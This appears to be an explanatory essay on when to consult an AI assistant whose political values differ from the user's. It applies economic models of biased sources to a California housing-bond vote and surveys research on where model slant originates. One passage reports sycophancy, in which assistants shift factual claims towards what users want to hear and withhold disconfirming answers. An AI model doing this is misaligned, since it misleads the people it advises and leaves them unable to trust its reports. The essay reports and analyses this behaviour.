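# When to consult an AI assistant whose values differ from yours, and what a market of slanted assistants does to public belief

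## What slant is, and what it means for belief to improve or polarize

In November 2026 Californians had 14 ballot propositions to research, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). One of them, Proposition 1, was a measure to issue bonds for housing affordability programmes (California Secretary of State, *Official Voter Information Guide*, 2026). Suppose a voter leaned towards yes and wanted to test that view on an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. She could ask one that also leans towards yes, a like-minded source, or one that leans towards no, an opposed source. Economists who study biased sources argue that, for some decisions, a source that leans is more useful than the neutral one most people would recommend. Which lean helps depends on her starting belief, the stakes and how the slant works. Whether the public ends up better informed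 when everybody chooses this way is a separate and harder question.

Using chatbots for election information is still uncommon. In an October Pew Research Center survey, 8% of US adults did so, according to Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. Of those users, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to a news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is about 3% of all adults.

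### Value slant and belief slant

An assistant can lean in its values or in its account of the facts. Before she consults anyone, the voter gives a probability of 60%, her prior, to the claim that the bond will bring rents down. (All the numbers about her are invented.) She thinks rejecting a bond that would have worked is exactly as bad as approving one that fails, so she votes yes whenever the claim seems more likely than not.

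One assistant agrees with her about the 60% but treats a failed bond as twice as bad as a missed chance to lower rents. With that weighting, a yes vote makes sense only if the probability of lower rents is above two thirds, so the assistant recommends no. This is value slant, a tendency to weigh outcomes differently from the user and so to recommend different acts on the same facts. Another assistant weighs the two mistakes as she does but puts the chance of lower rents at 40%, so it also recommends no. This is belief slant, a tendency to report the facts as favouring one side.

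The standard model of the news market keeps the same two things apart. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of the theory of media bias, give each reader a prior and, separately, a payoff for acting correctly in each state of the world. If p is the probability that the bond works, and a correct yes is worth Y and a correct no is worth N, the best vote is yes when

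p × Y > (1 − p) × N, which is the same as p > N / (Y + N).

Belief slant changes p, and value slant changes Y and N. A one-word answer shows only which side of the threshold the assistant is on, so the voter who reads "no" cannot tell which kind of slant the assistant has.

If the assistant gives a probability and its reasons, she can separate the two. She can take the 60% from the assistant that gives borrowing heavy weight, ignore that weighting and vote yes. The other assistant's 40% is a claim about rents that she can check elsewhere. Stated probabilities therefore help more against value slant than against belief slant, because seeing a wrong 40% does not correct it, and an assistant can choose reasons that suit its side.

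Real requests often mix goals with factual judgements. *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat who wanted to help stop a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised voting for the incumbent over another candidate. The goal was Taylor's, but the judgement about which candidate best served it was a factual claim that could have been wrong.

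### Commission and omission

Belief slant can come from what an answer includes or from what it leaves out. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, built a laboratory experiment on that difference. In bias by commission, a source names its own side when it does not know the answer. For example, a yes-leaning assistant is asked whether an earlier housing bond lowered rents, finds no usable study, and answers that it did. In bias by omission, a source shows only true evidence for its own side and withholds the rest. The same assistant might find two sound studies, one in which rents fell and one in which they didn't, and cite only the one in which they fell. A fact-checker would find no error in this answer. The experiment uses a milder form of omission, in which each source can reveal either answer but reveals one of them more often.

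Gentzkow and colleagues draw a similar but not identical distinction, defining bias as a systematic difference in how outlets turn the same facts into reports. Their example is a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened its report with US forces killing at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times opened with American commanders' vows and with Iraqis who disputed the death toll. Al Jazeera's website reported that the only corpses at the hospital were those of civilians. Readers could form quite different impressions of the battle from these reports, even though none of the outlets had clearly lied.

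Their survey then sorts bias into distortion and filtering. Distortion covers false reports and needless silence, as when an outlet has room to report a scandal in its favoured party but does not. Filtering occurs when a report has to convey less than the facts behind it, as when an editor picks some facts out of many or reduces a long assessment to an endorsement. Commission is distortion, but omission can be either. It is distortion if the assistant could easily have mentioned the second study, and filtering if the user asked for one sentence. The one-word vote recommendation is also filtering, so the problem it raises is not specific to AI advice.

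The distinction between distortion and filtering matters because a truthful report is always at least as informative as a distorted one, but filters can't be ranked this way. A filter that favours one side can be the best one for some decisions. Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that bias has no inherent link to welfare. They also treat bias as relative, in that one outlet can be to the right of another, but calling an outlet unbiased makes sense only in special cases. Whether a source is "like-minded" or "opposed" also depends on the user. The yes-leaning assistant that is like-minded for this voter is opposed for her neighbour who leans towards no.

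### Updating on a slanted answer

Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a probability in the light of a message. The user asks how likely the message was if the claim is true and how likely if it is false, and weights each by her prior:

belief after the message = p × (chance of message if true) / [p × (chance if true) + (1 − p) × (chance if false)]

The voter, whose prior is 60%, consults a yes-leaning assistant that has the answer half the time. If the assistant is biased by commission, it answers "no" when it has the answer and the claim is false, and "yes" otherwise. If it is biased by omission, it shows proof when it has proof that the claim is true, and otherwise shows nothing.

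| How the yes-leaning assistant is biased | Message | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By commission | "Yes" | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| By commission | "No" | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| By omission | Proof of yes | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| By omission | Nothing | 50% | 100% | 43% |

Each assistant has one conclusive message, which it sends only when one particular answer is true. Under commission that message is the "no", which goes against the assistant's lean, and under omission it is the proof of yes, which goes with the lean. Silence from the omitting assistant is evidence against the bond, because that assistant tends to show proof when it has it.

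A user who understands the slant cannot expect it to raise or lower her belief on average. If the assistant is biased by commission, she expects to hear "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, so her average belief afterwards is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 0%, or 60%, the same as before she asked. The average is also unchanged if the assistant is biased by omission.

It fails if she misreads the source. If she assumes every "yes" comes from an assistant that has the answer, her belief jumps to 100% each time and her average belief rises to 80%. If she treats silence as uninformative, her average belief under omission rises to 72%. The second mistake is easy to make, and Charness and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which many people neglected missing information. To calculate correctly, she would also need facts that users of commercial assistants rarely have. In NPR's *People are asking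 ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista pointed out that AI companies do not disclose how they train their models or how the models choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases might shape an answer.

### Where an assistant's slant comes from

Slant can enter a model at several points, starting with pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three open model families and sorted the documents by political leaning. Most documents had none, but among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by factors from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those the models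 expressed (0.88), and most models already showed this match before any further training. A correlation over eight issues is weak evidence of causation, but it fits the common assumption that models inherit their leanings from their training data.

In post-training, which follows pre-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, attribute the slant to post-training. They asked seven small models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a conflict. Six were close to neutral beforehand. Post-training moved six of the seven in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. No other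 Chinese model ended up clearly pro-China, so the general pattern rests on shifts of very uneven size. Because the comparison treats post-training as a single step, it cannot separate the effect of the human ratings from that of the example answers developers supply.

The two findings conflict less than the second title suggests. One concerns welfare, migration and similar policies, while the other concerns disputes between states. Bladon and Bent also accept that their early-stage models may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal. Post-training data can have its own slant. The most lopsided dataset that Ceron and colleagues examined was for teaching a model to follow instructions.

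Developers also steer a finished model with written instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work by Bućan and colleagues in which a persona written into those instructions determined the political answers, regardless of the underlying model. An operator who wants a partisan assistant may therefore not need to train the model at all. The large companies say they aim for nonpartisan assistants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told users to expect balanced responses that help them reach their own conclusions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

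Many assistants search the web before they answer and take on the slant of what they find. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Some campaign strategists have responded by publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found problems with accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Because the figure combines all three problems, it is little help in measuring slant alone.

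The last route is personalization, in which an assistant adapts its answers to what it knows about the person asking. Taylor asked Claude for links to progressive groups and got voter guides to match. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate in a Republican primary and got a name. Adapting to a user's values in this way removes value slant, and that is much of what makes such advice worth having. Sycophancy is a related but harmful habit in which an assistant shifts its answers, including its factual claims, towards what the user seems to want to hear. This creates belief slant in favour of whatever the user already thought. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* traces sycophancy to training on human preferences, which teaches models to agree with users' stated beliefs. In a single conversation, sycophancy can be hard to tell apart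 from adapting to the user's values.

### Accuracy, decisions and the gap between groups

Most discussion of whether assistants are good for public debate conflates three outcomes: whether people's beliefs get closer to the truth, whether people make better decisions by their own standards, and whether groups move closer to each other. Any of these can improve while another gets worse.

Suppose the voter thinks the bond will bring each household $600 in benefits at a cost of $500, when the true figures are $400 and $300. She overestimates both by $200, so the errors cancel and she rightly favours yes. Now an assistant that leans towards no shows her sound evidence that the benefits are only $400 and doesn't mention the cost. If she infers nothing from the omission, she compares $400 in benefits with $500 in costs and votes no. Her decision is worse, even though her belief about the benefits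 is more accurate and her belief about the cost is unchanged.

Decisions can also improve without any learning. A voter who follows a good recommendation that fits her values votes better, but may know no more about housing than before. People can also feel informed without having learned much. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who filled in a ballot with Claude in under half an hour, called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". He may be right, but Batista worried in NPR's report that people leave such conversations more confident without having learned more.

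The gap between groups is an even weaker guide to whether beliefs have improved. Suppose the bond does lower rents, and supporters start out 60% confident that it does while opponents start at 30%. Both groups read good evidence, but opponents trust it less, so supporters rise to 90% and opponents to 40%. Everyone is closer to the truth, yet the gap has grown from 30 points to 50. If both groups instead believe the same false report and fall to 20% and 10%, the gap shrinks to 10 points even though everyone is further from the truth.

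Belief polarization is a growing gap between groups in what they hold to be true or right. Two groups can agree on every fact about a bond measure and still vote differently because they disagree about what is right, and accurate information may not change that. Affective polarization is a growing gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, and it can change independently of belief polarization. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. Those who used the guide, a chatbot designed to be nonpartisan, felt more positively about the other party's supporters, but this doesn't show whether the two sides came to agree on anything.

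Sorting, finally, is people with different politics choosing different sources. People often cite it as if it were polarization, but readers of two rival newspapers may come away with the same beliefs if both papers report the main facts. With assistants, people can also get different accounts without sorting. Taylor and Johnson each got advice tailored to their own politics from general-purpose products, neither built for one party. Even two users of the same personalized assistant can get different accounts of the same ballot, and a survey of who uses which assistant would show no sorting.

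## Which source to consult for one decision: the theory

The argument that a biased source can be the better one goes back to *The value of biased information*, in which the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) asked how a rational person should use advice that is costly and sometimes wrong. Cognitive theories of decision-making had assumed selective exposure, the habit of turning to sources that share one's leanings. Calvert showed that in some circumstances a person who only wants to choose well will do the same, even if biased advice is no cheaper and no more pleasant to hear.

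### Advice against a known lean

Suppose a single score from 0 to 100 summed up all the evidence on the housing bond, with high scores favouring it. The voter already leans towards yes, so if she could see the score, she would vote no only below 30. Only her adviser can see it, and the adviser tells her just yes or no. If she follows an adviser who says no below 30, she votes exactly as she would have if she had seen the score. If she follows a neutral adviser who says no below 50, she votes no on scores between 30 and 50, when she would have voted yes. Acting on a one-word recommendation amounts to handing over the decision, so she wants an adviser who would turn the facts into a vote the way she would. Gentzkow and colleagues call this motive "delegation".

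An adviser who says no to anything below 80 is worse still, because that "no" covers so many bonds, including plenty she would like, that it gives her little reason to change her mind. Wing Suen's central argument in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) is that overcoming a strong prior takes strong contrary evidence, which an adviser who readily recommends the alternative can't supply. A "no" from the adviser who leans towards yes is much rarer, and she should act on it.

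Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where the conventional view is that good advisers are neutral. If a president is inclined to intervene abroad, and the most hawkish adviser, who has supported every previous intervention, opposes this one, the president learns that the plan has problems serious enough to outweigh the adviser's usual preference. A neutral adviser's objection carries less weight because neutral advisers also object to plans with ordinary drawbacks. Myers argues that such warnings matter especially to leaders who have to answer for foreign policy mistakes, and illustrates the point with three historical decisions. Three cases can't show how often leaders get such a warning, and most of the time the hawk will support intervention, which tells the president little.

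The hawk is also useful only to some presidents. A president who is firmly against intervening would not change course if the hawk advised it, and the hawk's advice against it would only confirm the president's decision.

### One source

A small invented model shows exactly when each source helps. The user's prior probability that the answer is yes is p, which is above one half, and she considers both mistakes equally bad. Each source has the answer with probability r, whichever answer is true. Sources can be biased in the two ways that Charness and colleagues distinguished, each in its simplest form. A source is better for her if it gives her a higher chance of voting correctly, judged by her own prior.

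Take commission first. The like-minded source says yes unless it has the answer and the answer is no. If the bond works, she hears yes and votes correctly. If it doesn't work, she votes correctly only when the source has the answer. Her chance of a correct vote is therefore

p + (1 − p) × r.

With a prior of 80% and a source that has the answer half the time, the chance of making the right decision is 90%, compared with 80% without a source.

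The opposed source says no unless it has the answer and the answer is yes. If she followed it, she would be right whenever the bond fails, but when the bond works she would be right only if the source had the answer. That gives p × r + (1 − p), which is 60% and worse than not asking. So she should ignore its "no", which only lowers her belief from 80% to 67%. Its "yes" would be proof, but she was going to vote yes anyway. Her chance of a correct vote is the larger of the two options,

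max(p, p × r + 1 − p),

or 80%, and the opposed source is worthless to her. It would start to be useful only if it had the answer more than 75% of the time. In general the threshold is (2p − 1) / p, so for the voter with a prior of 60% a source that has the answer a third of the time is good enough.

When the sources slant by omission, the two formulas swap. The like-minded source now shows any proof of yes it has, and the opposed source shows any proof of no. With a prior of 80% on yes, neither proof of yes nor silence from the like-minded source can change her vote. Proof of no can, so the opposed source raises her chance of a correct vote to 90%, while the like-minded source leaves it at 80%.

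| Source (has the answer half the time) | Correct votes, prior 60% | Correct votes, prior 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| Like-minded, by commission | 80% | 90% |
| Opposed, by commission | 70% | 80% |
| Like-minded, by omission | 70% | 80% |
| Opposed, by omission | 80% | 90% |
| Neutral, admits when it lacks the answer | 80% | 90% |
| Neutral, guesses at random when it lacks the answer | 75% | 80% |

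A like-minded source biased by commission and an opposed source biased by omission give her the same information in different words. Each has one message that proves her wrong, and sends it half the time when she is wrong. Otherwise, it leaves her slightly more confident. For a single decision, she should therefore pick the source whose conclusive message goes against her inclination. This supports the common advice to hear the other side only when that side is biased by omission rather than commission.

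The last two rows show that a neutral source does as well as the best slanted source in either column, whichever way the user leans, if it admits when it lacks the answer. If it always answers, guessing when it has to, it is worthless at 80%. A slanted assistant therefore beats a neutral one only when the neutral one hides its uncertainty, either because the format allows only one word or because the assistant bluffs.

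Consulting a like-minded source to make a better decision looks like an echo chamber from outside. The user with a prior of 80% who asks a like-minded source that bluffs will hear yes 90% of the time, which leaves her 89% confident. She will change her mind only the other 10% of the time. Burke (2008) notes in *Primetime Spin* that readers who only want to decide correctly will act as if they enjoy having their views confirmed. An observer can't tell from people's choice of agreeable sources alone whether they want comfort or information.

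### When one source is better informed

Real sources differ in quality as well as direction, and a well-informed opponent might be worth more than an ignorant ally. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, work out how much better informed the opponent must be. Their sources are biased by commission, and each has its own probability of wrongly naming its own side. Such an error can occur because the source lacks the answer and falls back on a default, slants its report deliberately, or garbles what it meant to convey.

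The condition is easiest to see by counting mistakes. A user who follows the like-minded source goes wrong only when the answer is no and the source lacks it. A user who follows the opposed source goes wrong only when the answer is yes and the source lacks it. The opposed source is better when

p × (1 − opposed r) < (1 − p) × (1 − like-minded r).

Solving for the opposed source's reliability gives

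opposed r > [2p − 1 + (1 − p) × like-minded r] / p.

With a prior of 80% and a like-minded source that has the answer half the time, the opposed source is the better one to consult only if it has the answer more than 87.5% of the time. With a prior of 60%, 67% is enough. Montanari and Nunnari express the same condition in error rates. The opposed source's error rate must be less than (1 − p) / p times the like-minded source's, where p is the prior.

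They then choose numbers for which the best source depends on the user's prior, a prediction they later test in an experiment. The opposed source has the answer 70% of the time and the like-minded source only 30%. A user with a prior of 60% should consult the opposed source, which lets her choose correctly 82% of the time, against 72% with the like-minded one. A user with a prior of 80% should consult the like-minded source, which lets her choose correctly 86% of the time, because disagreement from the opposed source isn't strong enough evidence to change her mind. The opposed source has the answer more than twice as often, but that answer is usually that she was right, and she would have acted on that belief anyway.

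Under omission the same inequality holds with the roles reversed, so it is the like-minded source that needs the large advantage.

Montanari and Nunnari also point out that an outlet's reliability can vary with the subject. A left-leaning outlet might report very accurately on climate change but less accurately on topics that challenge progressive values. A user who applies the theory would therefore have to judge sources separately for each question, which would be a lot of work for a voter deciding on 14 ballot propositions.

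### Adding a second source

People can usually consult more than one source. Suppose the user with a prior of 80% has asked a like-minded source that bluffs, and now has a 90% chance of voting correctly. She has time to ask one more source, which also has the answer half the time.

Adding an opposed source leaves her chance of being right at 90%. If the first source says no or the second says yes, the answer is settled. Otherwise each source has named its own side, the two reports cancel, and her belief returns to exactly 80%. She then votes yes, as she would have done without the second source. Adding a second like-minded source instead raises her chance of being right to 95%, because she is then wrong only if the answer is no and both sources lack that answer.

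That seems to count against the familiar advice to read one source from each side. But the pair of opposite sources has a different advantage, which becomes clear when people with other priors use it.

| Pair of sources, both biased by commission | User 80% sure of yes | Undecided user | User 80% sure of no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that lean towards yes | 95% | 87.5% | 80% |
| One of each | 90% | 75% | 90% |
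| Two that lean towards no | 80% | 87.5% | 95% |

The mixed pair settles the question half the time, whatever the answer is, and otherwise leaves each user with her original belief, so it halves everybody's expected mistakes. Two sources with the same lean reduce mistakes by more than half for users who share that lean, but don't reduce them at all for users who are confident of the opposite. If a classroom were split evenly between the two confident groups, giving everyone the mixed pair would produce 90% correct votes, compared with 87.5% for either matched pair. The middle column shows a less intuitive result, which is that even a user with no leaning does better with a matched pair than with the mixed pair. Burke reaches a similar conclusion in a model of the news market, where an unbiased reader prefers biased news because it is unlikely to produce conflicting reports.

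Stakes matter in the same way as priors. Suppose a user is 80% sure the bond will work but thinks a failed bond is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity. She needs to be at least 91% sure before voting yes, so without further evidence she votes no. A single "yes" from a source that leans towards yes takes her only to 89%, so that source is useless to her. A source that leans towards no halves her expected losses, because it can prove that the bond is safe to approve. A source is like-minded for her if it leans towards the vote she would cast, which can differ from the answer she thinks more likely.

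All the figures for pairs assume that whether one source has the answer is unrelated to whether the other does. But two assistants that learned from the same documents will often lack the answer to the same questions. If they always lack the same answers, a second like-minded source adds nothing, and the 95% falls back to 90%. The overlap doesn't hurt the mixed pair, because the two sources agree when both have the answer and disagree when both lack it, so the user can tell which case she is in. With enough overlap, reading one source from each side is therefore at least as good as any other pair for every user in the table.

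People also receive information they didn't choose. *Optimal News Bias with External Information* (Lorenzo Vidal and Richter, 2024) asks which source someone should pick if she expects a friend to pass on another source's report before she decides. Suppose the voter with a prior of 60% knows that a friend will send her the answer of an assistant that leans towards no. By the earlier rule, she should pick an assistant that leans towards yes, which would give her 80% correct votes. But a second assistant that leans towards no gives her 85%. If the friend's assistant says yes, the question is settled. If it says no, her belief drops to 43%, so she now leans towards no and is better served by an assistant that does too.

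Lorenzo Vidal and Richter find the same pattern with sources whose reports are never conclusive. In their example, Ann is 60% sure that the left-wing policy is correct. Each source reports correctly 80% of the time when its own side's policy is correct and 50% of the time when the other side's is. Alone, Ann should read the left-leaning source. If her friend Bob is going to share a right-leaning report, she should read the right-leaning source too, but the gain is tiny. She then votes correctly 70.6% of the time, compared with 70.0% if she reads the left-leaning source.

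In the theory, uncertain people should choose a source with the same slant as the information they already expect to receive, provided that information is of similar quality to their own sources. More confident people may do better with a source of the opposite slant. Very confident people should choose like-minded sources, and the most confident gain nothing from either kind of source. Friends who share news therefore have a reason to read the same side even if none of them is partisan, and a person's prior alone doesn't predict what she should read.

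Expecting a second report can even make the first one worth having. In the worked model, a user with a prior of 75% gains nothing from one opposed source that bluffs, but two of them raise her chance of a correct vote from 75% to 81%, because two contradictions together are enough to change her mind. Lorenzo Vidal and Richter suggest that a government might best get Covid vaccine sceptics to look for information by convincing them that its campaign would detect a vaccine that doesn't work. Its assurance that the vaccine does work is then credible, for the same reason as the hawk's objection.

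### Dividing attention over time

The models so far fix the number of sources in advance. Che and Mierendorff (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, let the user decide when to stop asking. She chooses between a left-wing and a right-wing policy and can divide her attention between a left-leaning and a right-leaning source, at a constant cost per unit of time. Both sources are biased by commission. Each mostly repeats its own side's line, but if the other side is right, the source will eventually release news that proves this.

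While she waits for such news, silence on the matter is itself evidence. If p is her belief that the right-wing policy is correct, α the share of her attention on the left-leaning source and λ the rate at which conclusive news arrives, her belief changes at the rate

dp/dt = −λ × (2α − 1) × p × (1 − p).

If she reads only the left-leaning source, α is 1 and her belief drifts left, because she keeps seeing no proof of the right-wing case. If she reads only the right-leaning source, her belief drifts right. If she splits her attention evenly, her belief doesn't move, just as the mixed pair's two answers cancelled each other out.

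The best plan depends on how confident the person is at the start. Someone who is nearly certain should act at once, because she is unlikely to learn anything worth the effort. Someone fairly confident should follow the source that shares her view. If it doesn't contradict her within a limited time, she becomes confident enough to stop, at the risk of being wrong. Someone with a moderate belief should follow the source that leans against her view. If that source doesn't produce proof that she was right, she grows more doubtful, until she divides her attention equally between the two sources and waits for proof one way or the other, which may take a long time but ensures that she doesn't make a mistake.

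Moderates should choose the opposed source, even though it is the worse one for a single question. The two-period example in the paper's 2018 draft helps explain why. The user gains 1 for a correct choice and loses 1 for a wrong one. She may consult a source once or twice, and each consultation reduces her payoff by 0.125. A source has the decisive news 85% of the time when there is any to find. She should act at once if her belief is below 7% or above 93%, start with the like-minded source if it is between 7% and 27% or between 73% and 93%, and start with the opposed source if it is between 27% and 73%.

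Take a user who is 70% confident in the right-wing policy. The like-minded source can only prove her wrong, which happens about 26% of the time. Otherwise she becomes 94% confident and stops. Overall, this plan leads her to the wrong choice 4.5% of the time. The opposed source can prove her right, and because she probably is right, it does so on the first consultation about 60% of the time. If it doesn't, her confidence drops to 26%. She now favors the other policy, which makes the same source the like-minded one, and she consults it once more. This plan takes 1.4 consultations on average and cuts her mistakes to 1.6%. After costs it is worth 0.793, against 0.785 for consulting the like-minded source, which is a small advantage. The advantage depends on being able to ask again, because a first consultation that fails to prove her right is too weak to act on alone.

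Che and Mierendorff describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy. When users are nearly certain, a like-minded source gets them to a decision quickly, and the mistakes it leaves are unlikely anyway. When they are less certain, reaching confidence this way takes longer and the remaining risk matters more, so the opposed source can be the better choice. This also depends on how hard information is to get. If it is very hard, everybody should act at once. If it is moderately hard, everybody who learns anything should use a like-minded source. Moderates have a reason to follow the opposed source only when information is easy to get.

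The opposed source is also best over a wider range of beliefs when mistakes are more serious. In the limiting case where mistakes are unacceptable, it is best whatever you believe. Che and Mierendorff compare this to a scientist who accepts only proof or disproof. She first tries to prove the hypothesis she believes, and looks for a disproof only after enough failures have made her doubt it. A juror who might convict an innocent person, or a patient deciding on an irreversible operation, has more reason to proceed this way than a voter whose ballot will rarely decide the outcome.

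Applied to news, the model predicts that a moderately right-wing voter will look for support for the right in left-wing outlets, because they hold pro-right evidence to a high standard and any they publish is therefore convincing. It also predicts that partisans will read their own side and, unless contradicted, become more extreme. The draft cites a study by Chiang and Knight in which newspaper endorsements of presidential candidates swayed readers only when they went against the paper's usual lean. That supports the assumption that readers discount for slant, but not the prediction about which outlets they choose.

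If sources slant by omission, the advice reverses again. A like-minded outlet then shows only evidence for its own side, so it is the one that can prove a moderate right. Moderates should therefore consult like-minded outlets, and confident people should consult opposing ones.

An election adds a deadline, which the model leaves out. Che and Mierendorff expect their main results to hold if the deadline is far enough away. But in the two-period example, a person always uses the last consultation on whichever source is like-minded at that point. A voter looking up a proposition the night before she posts her ballot is close to the single-question case, in which an opposed source that bluffs has little to offer. The model also assumes that both sources are equally likely to produce decisive news and that all such news is conclusive. Che and Mierendorff argue in the draft that the focus on conclusive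 news still holds when a wider range of sources is available.

### What the user has to know

All these results assume that the user knows which way each source leans, how strongly, and by which method. Getting the method wrong can undo the benefit. A user with a prior of 80% who mistakes an omitting source for a bluffing one will choose the like-minded source and gain nothing. The opposed source would have raised her chance of a correct vote to 90%.

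They also assume that she updates correctly, but the recommended choice works fairly well even if she doesn't. Suppose she takes every answer as proof. If she asks a like-minded source that bluffs, she will still vote the right way 90% of the time, because she should follow its answer anyway. An opposed source that bluffs is useless even to a careful user. If she asks one, she will follow its "no" when she should ignore it, and her correct votes will fall from the 80% she would get without asking to 60%.

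Hu, Kovach and Li (2023), in *Learning new bias*, model a reader who learns the slant of unfamiliar sources by comparing them with ones she knows. The method works if she is right about the familiar sources, but if she is convinced that a slanted source is neutral, she will misjudge new ones too. She might instead compare sources with her own reasoning, but Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, find that small biases in that reasoning can lead to large differences in which sources people trust. In their model, people who see a diverse set of sources can end up disagreeing about as much as people who see only their own side's. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, finds that when people are unsure of a source's slant and disagree about it, their beliefs can move apart even though they all see the same reports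 and update by Bayes's rule. In the worked model, where everyone knows the slant, the same message always moves everyone's beliefs in the same direction.

The slant also has to stay constant. If a company retrains an assistant or rewrites its instructions, its past answers are no longer a guide to how it leans. A like-minded source is valuable only because it says no when it has proof that the answer is no. A sycophantic assistant that withholds even that answer to agree with the user has no conclusive message left, so consulting it is no better than consulting nobody.

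Every percentage in the worked model assumes the user's prior is accurate, but it may be badly wrong. Gentzkow and colleagues make the related point that when people differ in their priors, and not just in what they value, some of them must be making systematic mistakes, so giving them the sources they want may not be best for them. Suppose a user is 80% sure of claims that turn out to be true only 20% of the time. A like-minded source that bluffs would raise her share of correct decisions from 20% to 60%. An opposed source that bluffs would raise it to 90% if she followed it. But her prior would lead her to ignore its objections, so she would stay at 20%.

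## Advisers with aims of their own, and competition between them

The sources discussed so far follow fixed rules, such as naming their own side whenever they lack the answer. A lobbyist or a campaign chooses words for their effect on the listener, and a sensible listener takes that into account. An AI assistant can be in the same position as the lobbyist if the company that trains it, or the operator that writes its instructions, wants users to act in a particular way. An assistant's aims here are whatever its training and instructions steer users towards.

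### When talk is cheap

Suppose a city councillor has to decide how much to borrow for housing. As far as she knows, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. Her adviser knows the right amount but always wants the city to borrow $10 million more than that. He can say anything without penalty, and she can't check it. Economists call such advice cheap talk.

If she took his figures at face value, he would add $10 million to each. If she subtracted $10 million, he would add $20 million, so she can't rely on any exact figure. But he can credibly tell her whether the right amount is above or below $30 million. She then borrows the middle of the range he indicates, which is $15 million if he says "below" and $65 million if he says "above". If the right amount is $30 million, he wants her to borrow $40 million, which is equally far from $15 million and $65 million.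 He prefers $15 million when the right amount is smaller than $30 million and $65 million when it is larger, so he has no reason to lie.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions the adviser always divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in. The closer the two people's preferences, the more the person being advised can learn. The most informative arrangement for the councillor is as follows, where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

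| Extra borrowing the adviser wants | Ranges he can credibly report | Councillor's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | The exact amount | $0 |
| $1 million | 7 | $5.7 million |
| $5 million | 3 | $12.6 million |
| $10 million | 2 | $17.6 million |
| $25 million or more | 1, so she learns nothing | $28.9 million |

This is a strong argument for an adviser who shares the user's values. It is weaker for a yes-or-no vote, where the adviser can only influence a choice between two acts. For example, the hawk's objection to an intervention is still believable.

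It is also weaker when the user can check the advice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic models of advice into cheap talk and "verifiable disclosure", in which advisers can withhold information but not lie. An assistant that links to its evidence is closer to verifiable disclosure, while one that gives only a recommendation is closer to cheap talk.

### Disagreement as a reason to look for evidence

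An adviser may also have to find the facts before reporting them. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but starts with a different belief. He chooses how hard to look for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but can't falsify it.

Suppose the councillor thinks the right amount is about $50 million and her adviser thinks it is $70 million. Each would move halfway towards the figure in a good study. The adviser expects that figure to be about $70 million, which would raise her estimate to $60 million, so he has a reason to look for a study. He has this reason only because he thinks she is wrong about the facts. An adviser who shared her estimate would expect a study to leave it unchanged, even if he liked spending more.

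The adviser has a reason to hide the study if its figure is 30. It would move her to 40, but he started higher and now believes the right amount is 50, so he would rather keep quiet and leave her near her original figure. She knows this, so she treats silence as a bad sign. If his searches succeed half the time and her uncertainty is fairly wide (a standard deviation of $20 million), silence lowers her figure to about 47. Che and Kartik call this effect "prejudice", and it gives him another reason to look for something he can show her. He still shows her some unwelcome results. A study concluding that the city should borrow nothing would move him to 35 and her to 25. He shows it to her because 25 is closer to 35 than 47 is.

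Disagreement therefore makes the adviser search harder and hide more of what he finds. Che and Kartik find that, given a wide choice of advisers, the decision maker should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little. A small disagreement leads him to hide only a negligible amount, but his extra effort is not negligible. A small difference in values need not help, because it leads him to hide information without making him expect to change her mind. They also find that letting the adviser make the decision can reduce his effort, since he no longer has anyone to persuade.

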